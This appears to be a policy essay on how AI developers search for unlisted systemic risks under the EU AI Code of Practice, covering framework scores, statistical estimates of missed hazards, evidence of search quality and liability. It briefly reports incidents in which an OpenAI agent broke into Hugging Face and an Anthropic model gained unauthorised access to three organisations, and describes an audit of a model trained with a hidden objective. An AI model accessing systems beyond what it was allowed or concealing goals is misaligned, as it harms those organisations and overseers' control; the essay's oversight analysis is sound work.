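The scores may also overrate a company that breaks its promises. xAI had committed to share evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without a model card. Reviewers for the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) saw a persistent gap across the industry between published frameworks and actual safety practices. Only three companies scored above zero for finding unknown risks, and none of them is among the five that Stelling and colleagues consider most advanced. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies outside this group may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because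 they face less pressure to carry them out.

SaferAI's criteria also cover only whether a framework describes a process. SaferAI cannot tell whether the process is any good, which matters a lot for a search. The company in the earlier example could earn its 3 points with one carefully written paragraph, even if the psychiatrist and the supply-chain specialist spent their four weeks rerunning old tests. Better scores would then falsely reassure the public.

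The field's immaturity cannot explain the scores of zero, because under SaferAI's standard a bare acknowledgement is enough for 10% and a sparse plan can earn 25%. A company that doesn't know how long a search should take could say so and still promise to spend four weeks on one. The standard may still be too high for such a young field, since nobody knows how much time or expertise a good search needs. Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational and say that low scores may be natural at this stage.

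### How much depends on judgement

Raters have to decide whether a vague sentence deserves 0% or 10%, and reasonable people will disagree. NVIDIA received 10% for saying that it might test for emerging risks. OpenAI's framework mentions red teaming for unknown vulnerabilities but received 0%, perhaps because that passage is mainly about the security of OpenAI's systems.

SaferAI had one researcher score the first three dimensions and another score governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency, and the team discussed the scores until few disagreements remained. This should catch careless mistakes, but a reviewer who has seen a colleague's score may be biased towards it. The paper's description of the process doesn't include how often the researchers initially disagreed.

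OpenAI's score for unknown risks fell from 3% in July 2025 to zero in the paper, although its framework had apparently not changed. Meta's score for risk modelling fell from 69% to 41% over the same period, but Meta had revised its framework that July, which may explain some of the drop. Stelling and colleagues say they keep their method fixed so that readers can follow progress over time. However, the earlier version used five criteria for the search for unknown risks, and the paper uses two. One of the five, a promise not to interfere with outside testers' findings, is now under the transparency of test results, where all twelve companies scored zero.

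None of this changes the main result. If the raters had replaced every zero on unknown risks with a generous 10%, each of those nine companies would have gained half a point overall, and none would have come close to a moderate score on the search itself. The raters' judgement matters more for the overall ranking, where one or two points separate several companies.

### SaferAI's role in one of the frameworks

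SaferAI helped G42 write its framework and then ranked it third of the twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this help beside G42's results and give reasons for each score that anyone can check. They could also have asked someone outside SaferAI to score G42.

The ranking could have arisen without deliberate favouritism. SaferAI presumably advised G42 to include what SaferAI considers important, then found it when scoring the document. G42's advantage comes mostly from governance, where it scored 38% against a median of 20%. With a median governance score, its total would fall by 4.5 points, to about the same as Google DeepMind's.

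A similar concern applies to the criteria, because Campos, Papadatos and Murray co-wrote both the risk management framework behind SaferAI's benchmark and the paper that rates companies against it. The paper responds that the benchmark builds on long-established practice in other industries, and that an earlier survey found broad expert support for many of the practices it rewards. This is a fair defence of the criteria as a whole, but it does not settle whether the search for unlisted risks should count for 5 points or 20.

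G42's scores on the search for unlisted risks show no sign of special treatment. SaferAI helped G42 with its framework, which still scored only 10% for an internal search and zero for an external one. Either G42 was unwilling to commit to more, or nobody pressed it to.

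## Estimating how much a search has missed

Even a developer that searches for hazards as promised cannot count the ones it missed. It may be able to estimate their number, or the chance that the next test will reveal one, from patterns in what it found. Ecologists estimate the number of unseen animals and species this way, and software engineers have used their methods to estimate the number of undiscovered bugs. A few researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI.

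### When two teams search the same system

The simplest check is to give two teams the same system and compare their lists. Potts, Anderson and colleagues did this for *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), at a London service that monitors patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Five people spent two hours using SWIFT, the structured "what if" method. Five others with similar jobs spent six hours using a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team asks how each step of a process could fail.

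The SWIFT group found 61 risks and the FMEA group found 72. The FMEA group missed 33 of the SWIFT risks entirely, and the SWIFT group missed 42 of the FMEA risks. Of the risks the FMEA group wanted to pursue, it gave 12 its highest rating, and none of those 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list. The groups had unequal time, so the results don't compare the methods fairly, but each group missed dozens of risks that colleagues found on the same day.

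Teams can disagree even when they use the same method. Two English hospital teams each applied failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to the use of two antibiotics. Each listed 50 possible failures, and only 17 were on both lists. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the lists with three years of incident reports. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of the 22 relevant incidents. Seven of the other nine involved missed doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed.

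Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, cite seemingly better results from experiments in the 1980s, in which HAZOP found 89% of the known hazards within its scope and 71% of those in accident reports. Both figures probably overstate how complete the searches were, because they exclude hazards that nobody had found and that had not yet caused an accident. In one of the experiments, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

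Such comparisons remain uncommon. Of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 used a single method.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If many animals in the second catch have marks, the population is probably small. For hazards, one team's list serves as the first catch and another team's list as the second.

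Suppose team A finds 30 hazards in an AI agent, team B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. Together they have found 36. Team B found 18 of team A's 30 hazards, or 60%. If it was equally good at finding the hazards that team A missed, its 24 hazards are 60% of the total, which is therefore 40:

30 × 24 / 18 = 40

By this estimate, four hazards remain. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) recommends a version by the statistician Douglas Chapman that corrects a bias in small samples. Chapman's version adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result, which gives a total of 39.8 here.

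Nobody appears to have published such a calculation for AI hazards, so this example is only an illustration. Potts and colleagues published one for the warfarin service. Caseley and colleagues published two for a British defence project in which two companies competing for a contract each kept a list of hazards.

| Comparison | First list | Second list | On both | Found in total | Estimated total |
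|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin service | 61 | 72 | About 23 | About 110 | 190 |
| Defence project, midway | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| Defence project, at the end | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

By the end of the defence project's assessment phase, the two companies seemed to have found almost all the hazards. Caseley and colleagues suggest that the companies' searches had matured. But a different safety auditor matched the lists each time, and a more generous auditor would find more overlap. The companies could also have missed the same hazards, because they worked to the same safety standard and user requirements and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects.

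The estimate for the warfarin service depends heavily on how one counts partial matches, such as the match between "unaware of patient transport needs" and a broader entry about patients' special requirements. Potts and colleagues counted each as half a match, which gave an estimated total of 190. Counting them as full matches would lower the total to about 150, and ignoring them would raise it to nearly 260.

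Software engineers have studied the accuracy of these estimates more closely. According to *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, no model is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the estimates are substantially too low. El-Emam and Laitenberger are more positive about using them only to decide whether to inspect a document again. In their simulations with two inspectors, Chapman's version led to better decisions than the usual practice of never reinspecting. An estimate can therefore justify another search even if it is a poor guide to how many defects remain.

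### Assumptions that AI hazards break

Capture-recapture usually assumes that the population stays the same between samples. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) explains that, with two samples, the method also commonly assumes independence, meaning that being in one sample does not affect the chance of being in the other. The simplest version further assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find.

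Teams that start from the same taxonomy are not independent. Suppose the agent in the example really has 40 hazards, and both teams begin with MIT's list of AI risks. They again find 30 and 24 hazards, but because the list directs them to the same places, 22 are now on both lists:

30 × 24 / 22 = 32.7

The teams have found 32 hazards, so the estimate suggests that less than one remains, but eight do. Their search looks more complete than before, although they have found fewer hazards.

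Something similar happened at the warfarin service, where both groups worked from the same diagram of tasks. The diagram covered only work under the service's direct control. Earlier investigations had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a major problem, but both lists largely omitted it. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles. The estimate of 190 is little guide to risks outside the diagram. Likewise, two AI teams that each studied a single purchasing agent would both miss the medicine shortage, however little their lists overlapped.

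The estimate will be too low if some hazards are harder to find than others, even when the teams are independent. A tester can notice an insulting reply in seconds, but emotional reliance may take months to appear. Suppose a chatbot has 60 hazards, and each team has an 80% chance of finding each of the 30 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 30 hard ones. Each team will find about 27 hazards, and about 19 or 20 will be on both lists, which gives an estimated total of about 37 instead of 60. More elaborate models allow for these differences, and *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) uses capture-recapture models to predict the number of bugs from many testers' reports. But no model can use the overlap to count hazards that no searcher could have found.

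The estimate can also be too high. If a developer asks engineers to look for security flaws and psychiatrists to look for harm to users, their lists will hardly overlap. If the lists had 30 and 24 hazards and shared only six, the estimated total would be 120, mostly because the developer divided up the work.

The population of AI hazards is not fixed. Between the two searches, a developer may give its model a new tool, or customers may connect it to other agents. Even a good estimate applies only to the system as it was when the teams searched it, and to the uses they considered.

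### Counting what turned up only once

If many people search, the developer can also look at how often each hazard appears. Suppose testers file 100 reports that describe 30 different hazards. Twelve of the hazards appear in only one report and six in exactly two. Because so many hazards appear only once, the testers have probably missed others.

The Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, puts a number on this. It squares the number of hazards seen once, divides by twice the number seen twice, and adds the result to the hazards already found:

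30 + 12² / (2 × 6) = 42

Chao's estimate suggests that 12 hazards are missing. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) describes the estimate as a lower bound, so the real number may be higher.

The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next report will describe a hazard nobody has reported before. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the idea while working on the German Enigma cipher, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). The estimate is the number of hazards reported only once divided by the number of reports, in this case 12 / 100, or 12%. Many hazards could remain even if the figure is low, because each could be very rare.

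Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these methods to fuzzing, which runs a program on automatically generated inputs to expose flaws. In tests on six programs, the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as testing continued, even though the fuzzer used earlier discoveries to choose new inputs and the methods assume random sampling. That is encouraging for AI red teaming, where testers also follow up promising leads. However, a fuzzer can automatically classify each input by its path through the program, while people have to decide whether two reports describe the same AI hazard.

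Those decisions can change the result greatly. Suppose a reviewer decides that six of the 12 hazards that appeared once are really three hazards, each described twice in different words. There are now 27 hazards, of which six appear once and nine appear twice. Without any further testing, the Chao1 estimate falls from 42 to 29, which reduces the estimated number of missing hazards from 12 to two. The Good-Turing estimate falls from 12% to 6%.

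Pal and colleagues saw a related effect in data from wearable motion sensors. The estimated share of real use with too little data behind it rose when they sorted the same recordings into 78 combinations of activity, sensor tilt and intensity of movement, rather than just 14 activities. A developer could make its search look more complete by doing the opposite and merging emotional reliance, overuse and distress after an outage into one broad hazard.

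### When testing finds nothing

If a developer runs a number of tests and sees no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below roughly three divided by the number of tests, with 95% confidence. After 300 clean tests, for example, the bound is about 1%, because if the rate were 1% or more, the chance of seeing no failures would be 5% or less.

The rule requires a lot of testing for rare disasters. To show that a failure happens less than once in 10 million conversations, a developer would need about 30 million conversations without that failure. The tests must also resemble real use and reveal the failure if it occurs. They must be independent too, since 300 versions of the same prompt provide much less evidence than 300 different conversations.

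The rule also assumes that the developer fixed the number of tests in advance. A developer that checks the result after every test and stops as soon as it looks good has many chances to stop on a result that looks good only by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a stopping rule that remains valid however often the developer checks.

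The method works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with €1 and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session is below 10%. In the boldest version, each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1, and each one with a new kind cuts it to a tenth. If the true chance is still 10% or more, the odds do not favour the gambler, who has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching €20. Reaching €20 is therefore good evidence that the chance has fallen below 10%.

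A gambler who started betting at the first session would need 32 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure. But early testing usually reveals many new kinds, so the gambler would quickly run out of money. Li and colleagues therefore combine bets of different sizes that start at different times.

The method was tested on about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 categories. At first, the chance that a session would contain a new category of failure was about 15%. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish that this chance had fallen below 10%. Another version of the method reduced the number of sessions that needed a fully reliable check to 896, but required 8,943 sessions in total.

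This applies the method to AI, but a 10% chance of a new failure would be far too high for a product that handles millions of sessions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method treats all failures alike, so a rare catastrophe counts no more than an ordinary bug. The developer also has to test on the tasks that users will bring, or know exactly how its test tasks differ from them, which it cannot know for uses that nobody has invented yet.

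### Deciding when to stop

Comparing teams' findings can expose a poor search without any of these formulas. If team B finds six genuine hazards that are not on team A's list, team A missed at least six. A high estimate of the number still missing is a good reason to keep looking, provided the teams covered the same ground and the reviewers matched their lists sensibly. A low estimate is much weaker evidence that little is missing, because a search looks more complete than it is when teams share sources or when some hazards are easier to find than others.

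The developer should therefore treat a low estimate as a reason to change the kind of search. If two red teams keep finding the same hazards in a purchasing agent, a third may add little, but an interview with a hospital buyer could reveal the medicine shortage. Potts and colleagues similarly recommend combining several methods, and say it remains an open question how much risk analysis is enough. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, a study of a chemical plant, Taylor sets the more modest goal that analysts should know which types of hazard they have not investigated.

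A developer might want to apply the formulas only to the most severe hazards, since those matter most for a release, but there would usually be too few of them for a reliable estimate. If one team found three severe hazards, another found four, and two were on both lists, the estimated total would be six, with one still missing. If a reviewer decided that one more pair of entries described the same hazard, the estimate would fall to four, with none missing.

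## How a developer could show that it has searched

A developer with a duty of conduct has to prove that it made a proper effort to search, even if it found no new risks. Statistical estimates of what a search missed can show that the search was poor, but they seldom confirm that it was good. The developer therefore needs records made at the time of the search and, preferably, some evidence produced by others. There is little guidance on what makes such records good. Ziosi and colleagues, for example, left recording and reporting out of their review to keep its scope manageable.

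### What the Code puts on record

Measure 7.3 of the Code requires the Model Report to describe how the developer looked for systemic risks, and to explain the developer's uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. The assumptions may be the most useful part for a reviewer, because a claim such as "few people will use this model for companionship" can be checked.

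The Model Report must contain much better evidence about tests than about the search. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks. It must also describe the access and resources that the evaluation teams had. The Code has no equivalent requirement for the people who compile the candidate risks, so a developer could document a month of cyber testing in detail and cover the search in a paragraph.

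Measure 7.2 adds something that works well for unlisted risks. The developer must state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's acceptability would fail. If one of them comes about, it must update the report. Measure 7.6 gives other examples of grounds for an update:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies or tools change materially.
- People start to use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways.
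- A serious incident or near miss involves this model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

A new paper about an unlisted danger could fall under the last of these. Each update comes with a changelog describing how and why the report changed, which an outsider with access can compare with public events. If a competitor's model causes a widely reported accident and a developer's next report doesn't mention it, the developer probably hasn't searched thoroughly.

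The developer must also assess its safety framework at least every 12 months after a release, or sooner if it has grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. The assessment covers whether the framework suits the next 12 months of development and use, and whether staff have followed it, with reasons for any lapses. This is the closest the Code comes to an audit of the search, but the developer does it itself. Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office access to the framework and its updates but does not mention the assessment.

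The Code requires developers to keep detailed descriptions of their models, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release, but it sets no such period for the record of "key decisions", where a rejected candidate risk would most likely appear.

### The AI Office's powers and their first use

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

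The power to examine a model is the most important one for judging a search. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) allows access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, including access that the developer's own employees don't have. The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. It can also appoint independent experts, after considering whether they have had a contract with the developer or another provider in at least the previous 12 months. The AI Office could therefore have outsiders run a second search that the developer cannot watch, and compare the results with those of the developer's own search.

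The first formal requests for information went out in August. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that they covered security, the access developers give outside evaluators, what developers do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. None of these topics is specifically the search for unlisted risks, but Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, which includes the duty to assess those risks.

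The AI Office then turned to the summer's incidents, in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

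Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Lawyers doubt this because the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. A formal case could produce the first official view on whether a frontier developer looked hard enough for a route to harm. It would do less to clarify the duty to look for new risk domains, since cyberattacks and loss of control were already on the Code's list.

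The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the Office's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it cannot examine many searches in depth. Evidence that a few people can check quickly is therefore more useful than long meeting minutes.

### Which evidence is strong

A piece of evidence is strong if a developer that had searched carelessly would struggle to produce it. Suppose a regulator begins by thinking that a careful search and a careless one are equally likely. If 90% of careful developers have a written procedure and 80% of careless ones do too, then seeing the procedure raises the probability of a careful search only from 50% to 53%:

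0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53

Now suppose an assessor hides a hazard in a test system, and that careful teams find such hazards 70% of the time and careless teams 10%. If the team finds this one, the probability rises to 88%:

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.88

The percentages are invented, but the difference between the two kinds of evidence is probably real. By the same reasoning, a bare statement that the search found nothing counts slightly against the developer, because careless searches are more likely than careful ones to find nothing.

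The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest. The order is a judgement, since nobody appears to have measured it.

| Evidence | What it can show | How a careless developer could still produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedure | The developer knows what a search involves | Copy another company's |
| Records of time, money and expertise | Capable people had a chance to find something | Pay experts to rerun old tests |
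| Versioned risk register, with rejected candidates and reasons | What the team considered, and why it dropped each candidate | Fill it with trivial risks, or write the reasons afterwards |
| Findings that changed a decision | The search had some influence | Publicise one small change and ignore larger findings |
| Independent replication | What a second team found that the first team missed | Hire a second team that thinks like the first |
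| Trial with a withheld hazard | Whether the team can find something nobody told it about | Save its best people for the trial |

A developer can make a register much harder to fake by having an outside body record the date of each version. The developer could give that body a digital fingerprint of the version, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters a word. The outside body would learn nothing about the contents, but could later confirm that the developer had not rewritten its reasons after an accident.

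Findings that changed a decision are persuasive because the company had to give something up to act on them. OpenAI paused access to its long-running model and built new tests from the failures it had seen, which was better evidence that it was searching than any procedure could be. But a developer should not lose credit merely because it had no such finding, or staff will start to exaggerate small ones.

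In a trial with a withheld hazard, an assessor chooses a hazard in the system or plants one, then asks the search team to report anything serious without telling them what the hazard is. The team has its usual time and tools. The closest published example in AI is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

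That result supports giving searchers deep access, but the teams knew they were in an exercise and probably expected to find something. A few successes also prove little, because a team with only a 50% chance of finding each planted hazard would find three out of three one time in eight. The assessor needs many hazards of different kinds, including some that arise from how people use a product, and has to keep replacing them as they become known.

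Even a team that does very well in trials may not have searched the model the company is about to release, so a regulator would want both the trial results and a register for that model.

### A short model file

METR's example framework is a good template for such a register. Its fictional developer reviews the Code's five broad types of risk, always selects the four specified risks, and selects others by criteria close to those in the Code's Appendix 1. The developer promises to describe, in the documentation published with each model, the specific risks it considered and why it included or excluded them. This goes further than Measure 7.3, which does not expressly require developers to document the risks they rejected. The template's passage on identification leaves out who searched, for how long, and what would reopen a decision, so a developer should add those details. METR warns that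 the example may not fully comply with the Code or represent METR's view of an ideal framework.

Fennick, a fictional developer, is about to release a model that hospitals and wholesalers will use to order supplies. The table shows two ways Fennick could record the same candidate risk.

| Field | Inadequate entry | Adequate entry |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Supply chain issues | Several buyers' agents see stocks of a medicine fall, order early, and together empty the market |
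| Source | Internal review | Interview with a hospital buyer on 3 March, and published warnings about interacting agents |
| Searchers | Safety team | A pharmacist, a supply-chain specialist and two engineers, for nine working days |
| Work done | The agent passed its tests | 50 simulated markets with 12 agents each. Stock ran out in 11 markets, against 2 when the buyers followed ordinary human ordering rules |
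| Decision | Not systemic | Not systemic for this release, because agents place under 1% of medicine orders |
| Disagreement | None recorded | The pharmacist disagrees, because one large wholesaler could change that figure within weeks |
| Effect on release | None | Fennick limits repeat orders by default |
| Reopen when | As appropriate | Agents place 5% of orders in any national market, or anyone reports a near miss |

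A reviewer could check the adequate entry by calling the hospital buyer, rerunning the simulation and asking where the 1% came from. The entry may still be wrong, and the pharmacist may turn out to have been right. The inadequate entry may have reached the right answer, but nobody can tell. The recorded disagreement is especially valuable, because staff who only wanted to appear to have searched would have little reason to record one.

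Fennick's file should also include searches that found nothing. One entry might read: "Six testers probed the voice mode for two weeks and found no new candidate risks. They worked only in English and French, and nobody used the product for more than three days in a row." The second sentence is more useful to a reviewer than the first, because emotional reliance would take longer than three days to appear.

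Writing full entries for hundreds of candidates would leave staff less time to search. Fennick could give minor candidates one line each and keep the longer form for anything that might be severe. It would need someone outside the team to check a sample of the one-line entries, because a serious risk could easily be among them.

### The precedent of the Digital Services Act

The EU already asks large internet companies for similar evidence. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks from their services every year, and before they launch features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The word "diligently" suggests a duty of conduct.

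The assessments have to cover four areas:

- illegal content
- fundamental rights
- elections, public debate and public security
- gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

These areas are so broad that a platform has to find the specific dangers itself, much as AI developers do under Appendix 1.1 of the Code.

Each platform must also pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. Under the Commission's audit rules, the auditor examines how the platform identified its risks, what information it used and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. But the platform also gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. If the auditor simply adopts them, the audit only tests the platform against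 its own standard.

The first assessments were due in August 2023, but most of the public reports came out only in November 2024. In a March 2025 analysis of them, the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of campaign and research organisations, criticised the platforms for concentrating on harmful content posted by users and neglecting risks from their own design, such as their recommendation systems. The reports also contained little data that outsiders could use to check whether safeguards worked, and little sign that platforms had consulted affected groups. AI developers could easily repeat the first fault by listing ways people misuse a model and overlooking how its friendly manner affects ordinary users.

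The Commission's own cases give a better idea of what evidence works. A missing assessment is easy to prove. In April 2024, for example, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok for launching a rewards programme in France and Spain without first assessing the risks. TikTok withdrew the programme from the EU and made a binding commitment not to bring it back.

In July 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that the shopping platform Temu had assessed its risks inadequately, relying on information about the industry in general rather than about its own marketplace. Commission staff had run a mystery shopping exercise on the platform and found that shoppers were very likely to come across illegal products. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm from addictive features such as endless scrolling. It said TikTok had disregarded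 signs of compulsive use, including how much time minors spent on the app at night.

The telling evidence in the Temu case came from independent examination of the service, which supports giving replication more weight than paperwork. Replication is harder for AI because outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, as they can shop on Temu, unless the developer cooperates or the Commission uses its powers. The Code also does not require an annual outside audit of the search.

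### Judging a past search without hindsight

Once a harm has happened, it looks easier to foresee than it was. In an experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), some participants had to decide whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% thought it should. Others had the same information but also learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed. Of these, 57% judged the city negligent. Warning people about the bias made no significant difference.

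There is a considerable risk that officials will judge a developer's search for AI dangers with hindsight. The Commission generally has five years after the conduct to impose a fine, so officials in 2031 could be judging a search from 2026. By then, a danger the search missed might be widely known.

Since warnings do little good, it is better to keep the outcome from the people who judge the search. An investigator could give reviewers the dated register without telling them what went wrong and ask whether the search was reasonable. The investigator could also mix in registers from developers that had no accident, or give a new team only the information available at the time and see whether it finds the risk. These methods best suit lesser incidents and routine inspections, because every reviewer would already know the outcome of a famous disaster.

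None of this excuses a developer for missing a risk that was already in a well-known catalogue when it searched.

### Confidentiality

A candid register is partly a list of ways to cause harm, so publishing all of it could be dangerous. The Code requires developers to give the AI Office their Model Reports without redactions, except where national security law requires them. They have to publish a summary at most, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards out of the summary.

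The European Commission also protects confidential documents during proceedings. A company under investigation may use documents from the Commission's file only in that case or related cases. Normally, only a limited number of named outside advisers can see the unredacted versions.

With so much kept secret, the public mostly has to trust the AI Office's judgement. Developers could reduce this problem by naming each candidate risk publicly, giving a one-sentence reason for the decision about it, and withholding details only where they would help an attacker. For example, few people could do harm by knowing that Fennick had considered medicine shortages.

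### When candour becomes evidence in court

The better a developer's records are, the more they may help someone who sues it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a California case about a Ford Pinto that caught fire, the jury saw evidence that Ford's crash tests had revealed the danger from the car's fuel tank and that the company knew of inexpensive remedies. In 1978 the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. A lawyer might well therefore advise a safety team to keep fewer records.

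The EU's new product liability directive could increase this worry. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. But the order covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. A company therefore risks losing the case if it hides its register, but has nothing to disclose if it never kept one.

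Samwald and colleagues offer some comfort in Recital (j), under which reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The recital does not mention recorded candidate risks. Other fields have gone further, and lawmakers could adapt several of their protections:

- American courts may not admit the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in claims for damages.
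- A 2005 American law protects certain safety analyses that hospitals share with patient safety organisations. It does not protect patients' original medical records.
- Under American federal rules of evidence, a claimant can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective or that the company was negligent.

The hospital model seems most suitable. A developer could share its speculative analysis with a safety body in confidence, while test results, incident records and release decisions would remain available to courts. Full immunity would be a mistake because it would protect a company that discovered a grave danger and ignored it, and would deprive injured people of their best evidence.

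Lawmakers could also give developers a reason to keep records by letting courts presume that a developer with no record of a search did not search. Signatories of the Code already have to keep track of their key decisions, so this rule would add little to their work. It would work better than immunity alone, because a company with something to hide would rather have no record than a protected one.

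### Whether any of this can be adequate

A sceptic could argue that no file can prove to the public whether a serious danger remains. An assessor who plants a hazard to test a search has to think of it first, and a second team may share the first team's blind spots because both work with the ideas of their time. Success in these tests might therefore show only that a team can find the kinds of hazard people already imagine. Companies would also learn to produce excellent files, whether or not their searches improved.

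The sceptic is right that danger remains, and no regulator should treat a good file as proof that a model has no unlisted risks. A developer that presents one as proof in its publicity is misleading people. But a duty of conduct concerns the effort, and evidence can distinguish a serious effort from a poor one. The right people, given enough time, can also find many of the risks that matter, including emotional reliance and the medicine shortage. A team that cannot find planted hazards of that kind will probably miss real ones.

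Proving that a search was bad is also much easier than proving that it was good. If Fennick's register omits a risk from a well-known catalogue, or its pharmacist spent the nine days on other work, the AI Office can establish a failure without knowing what a perfect search would have found.
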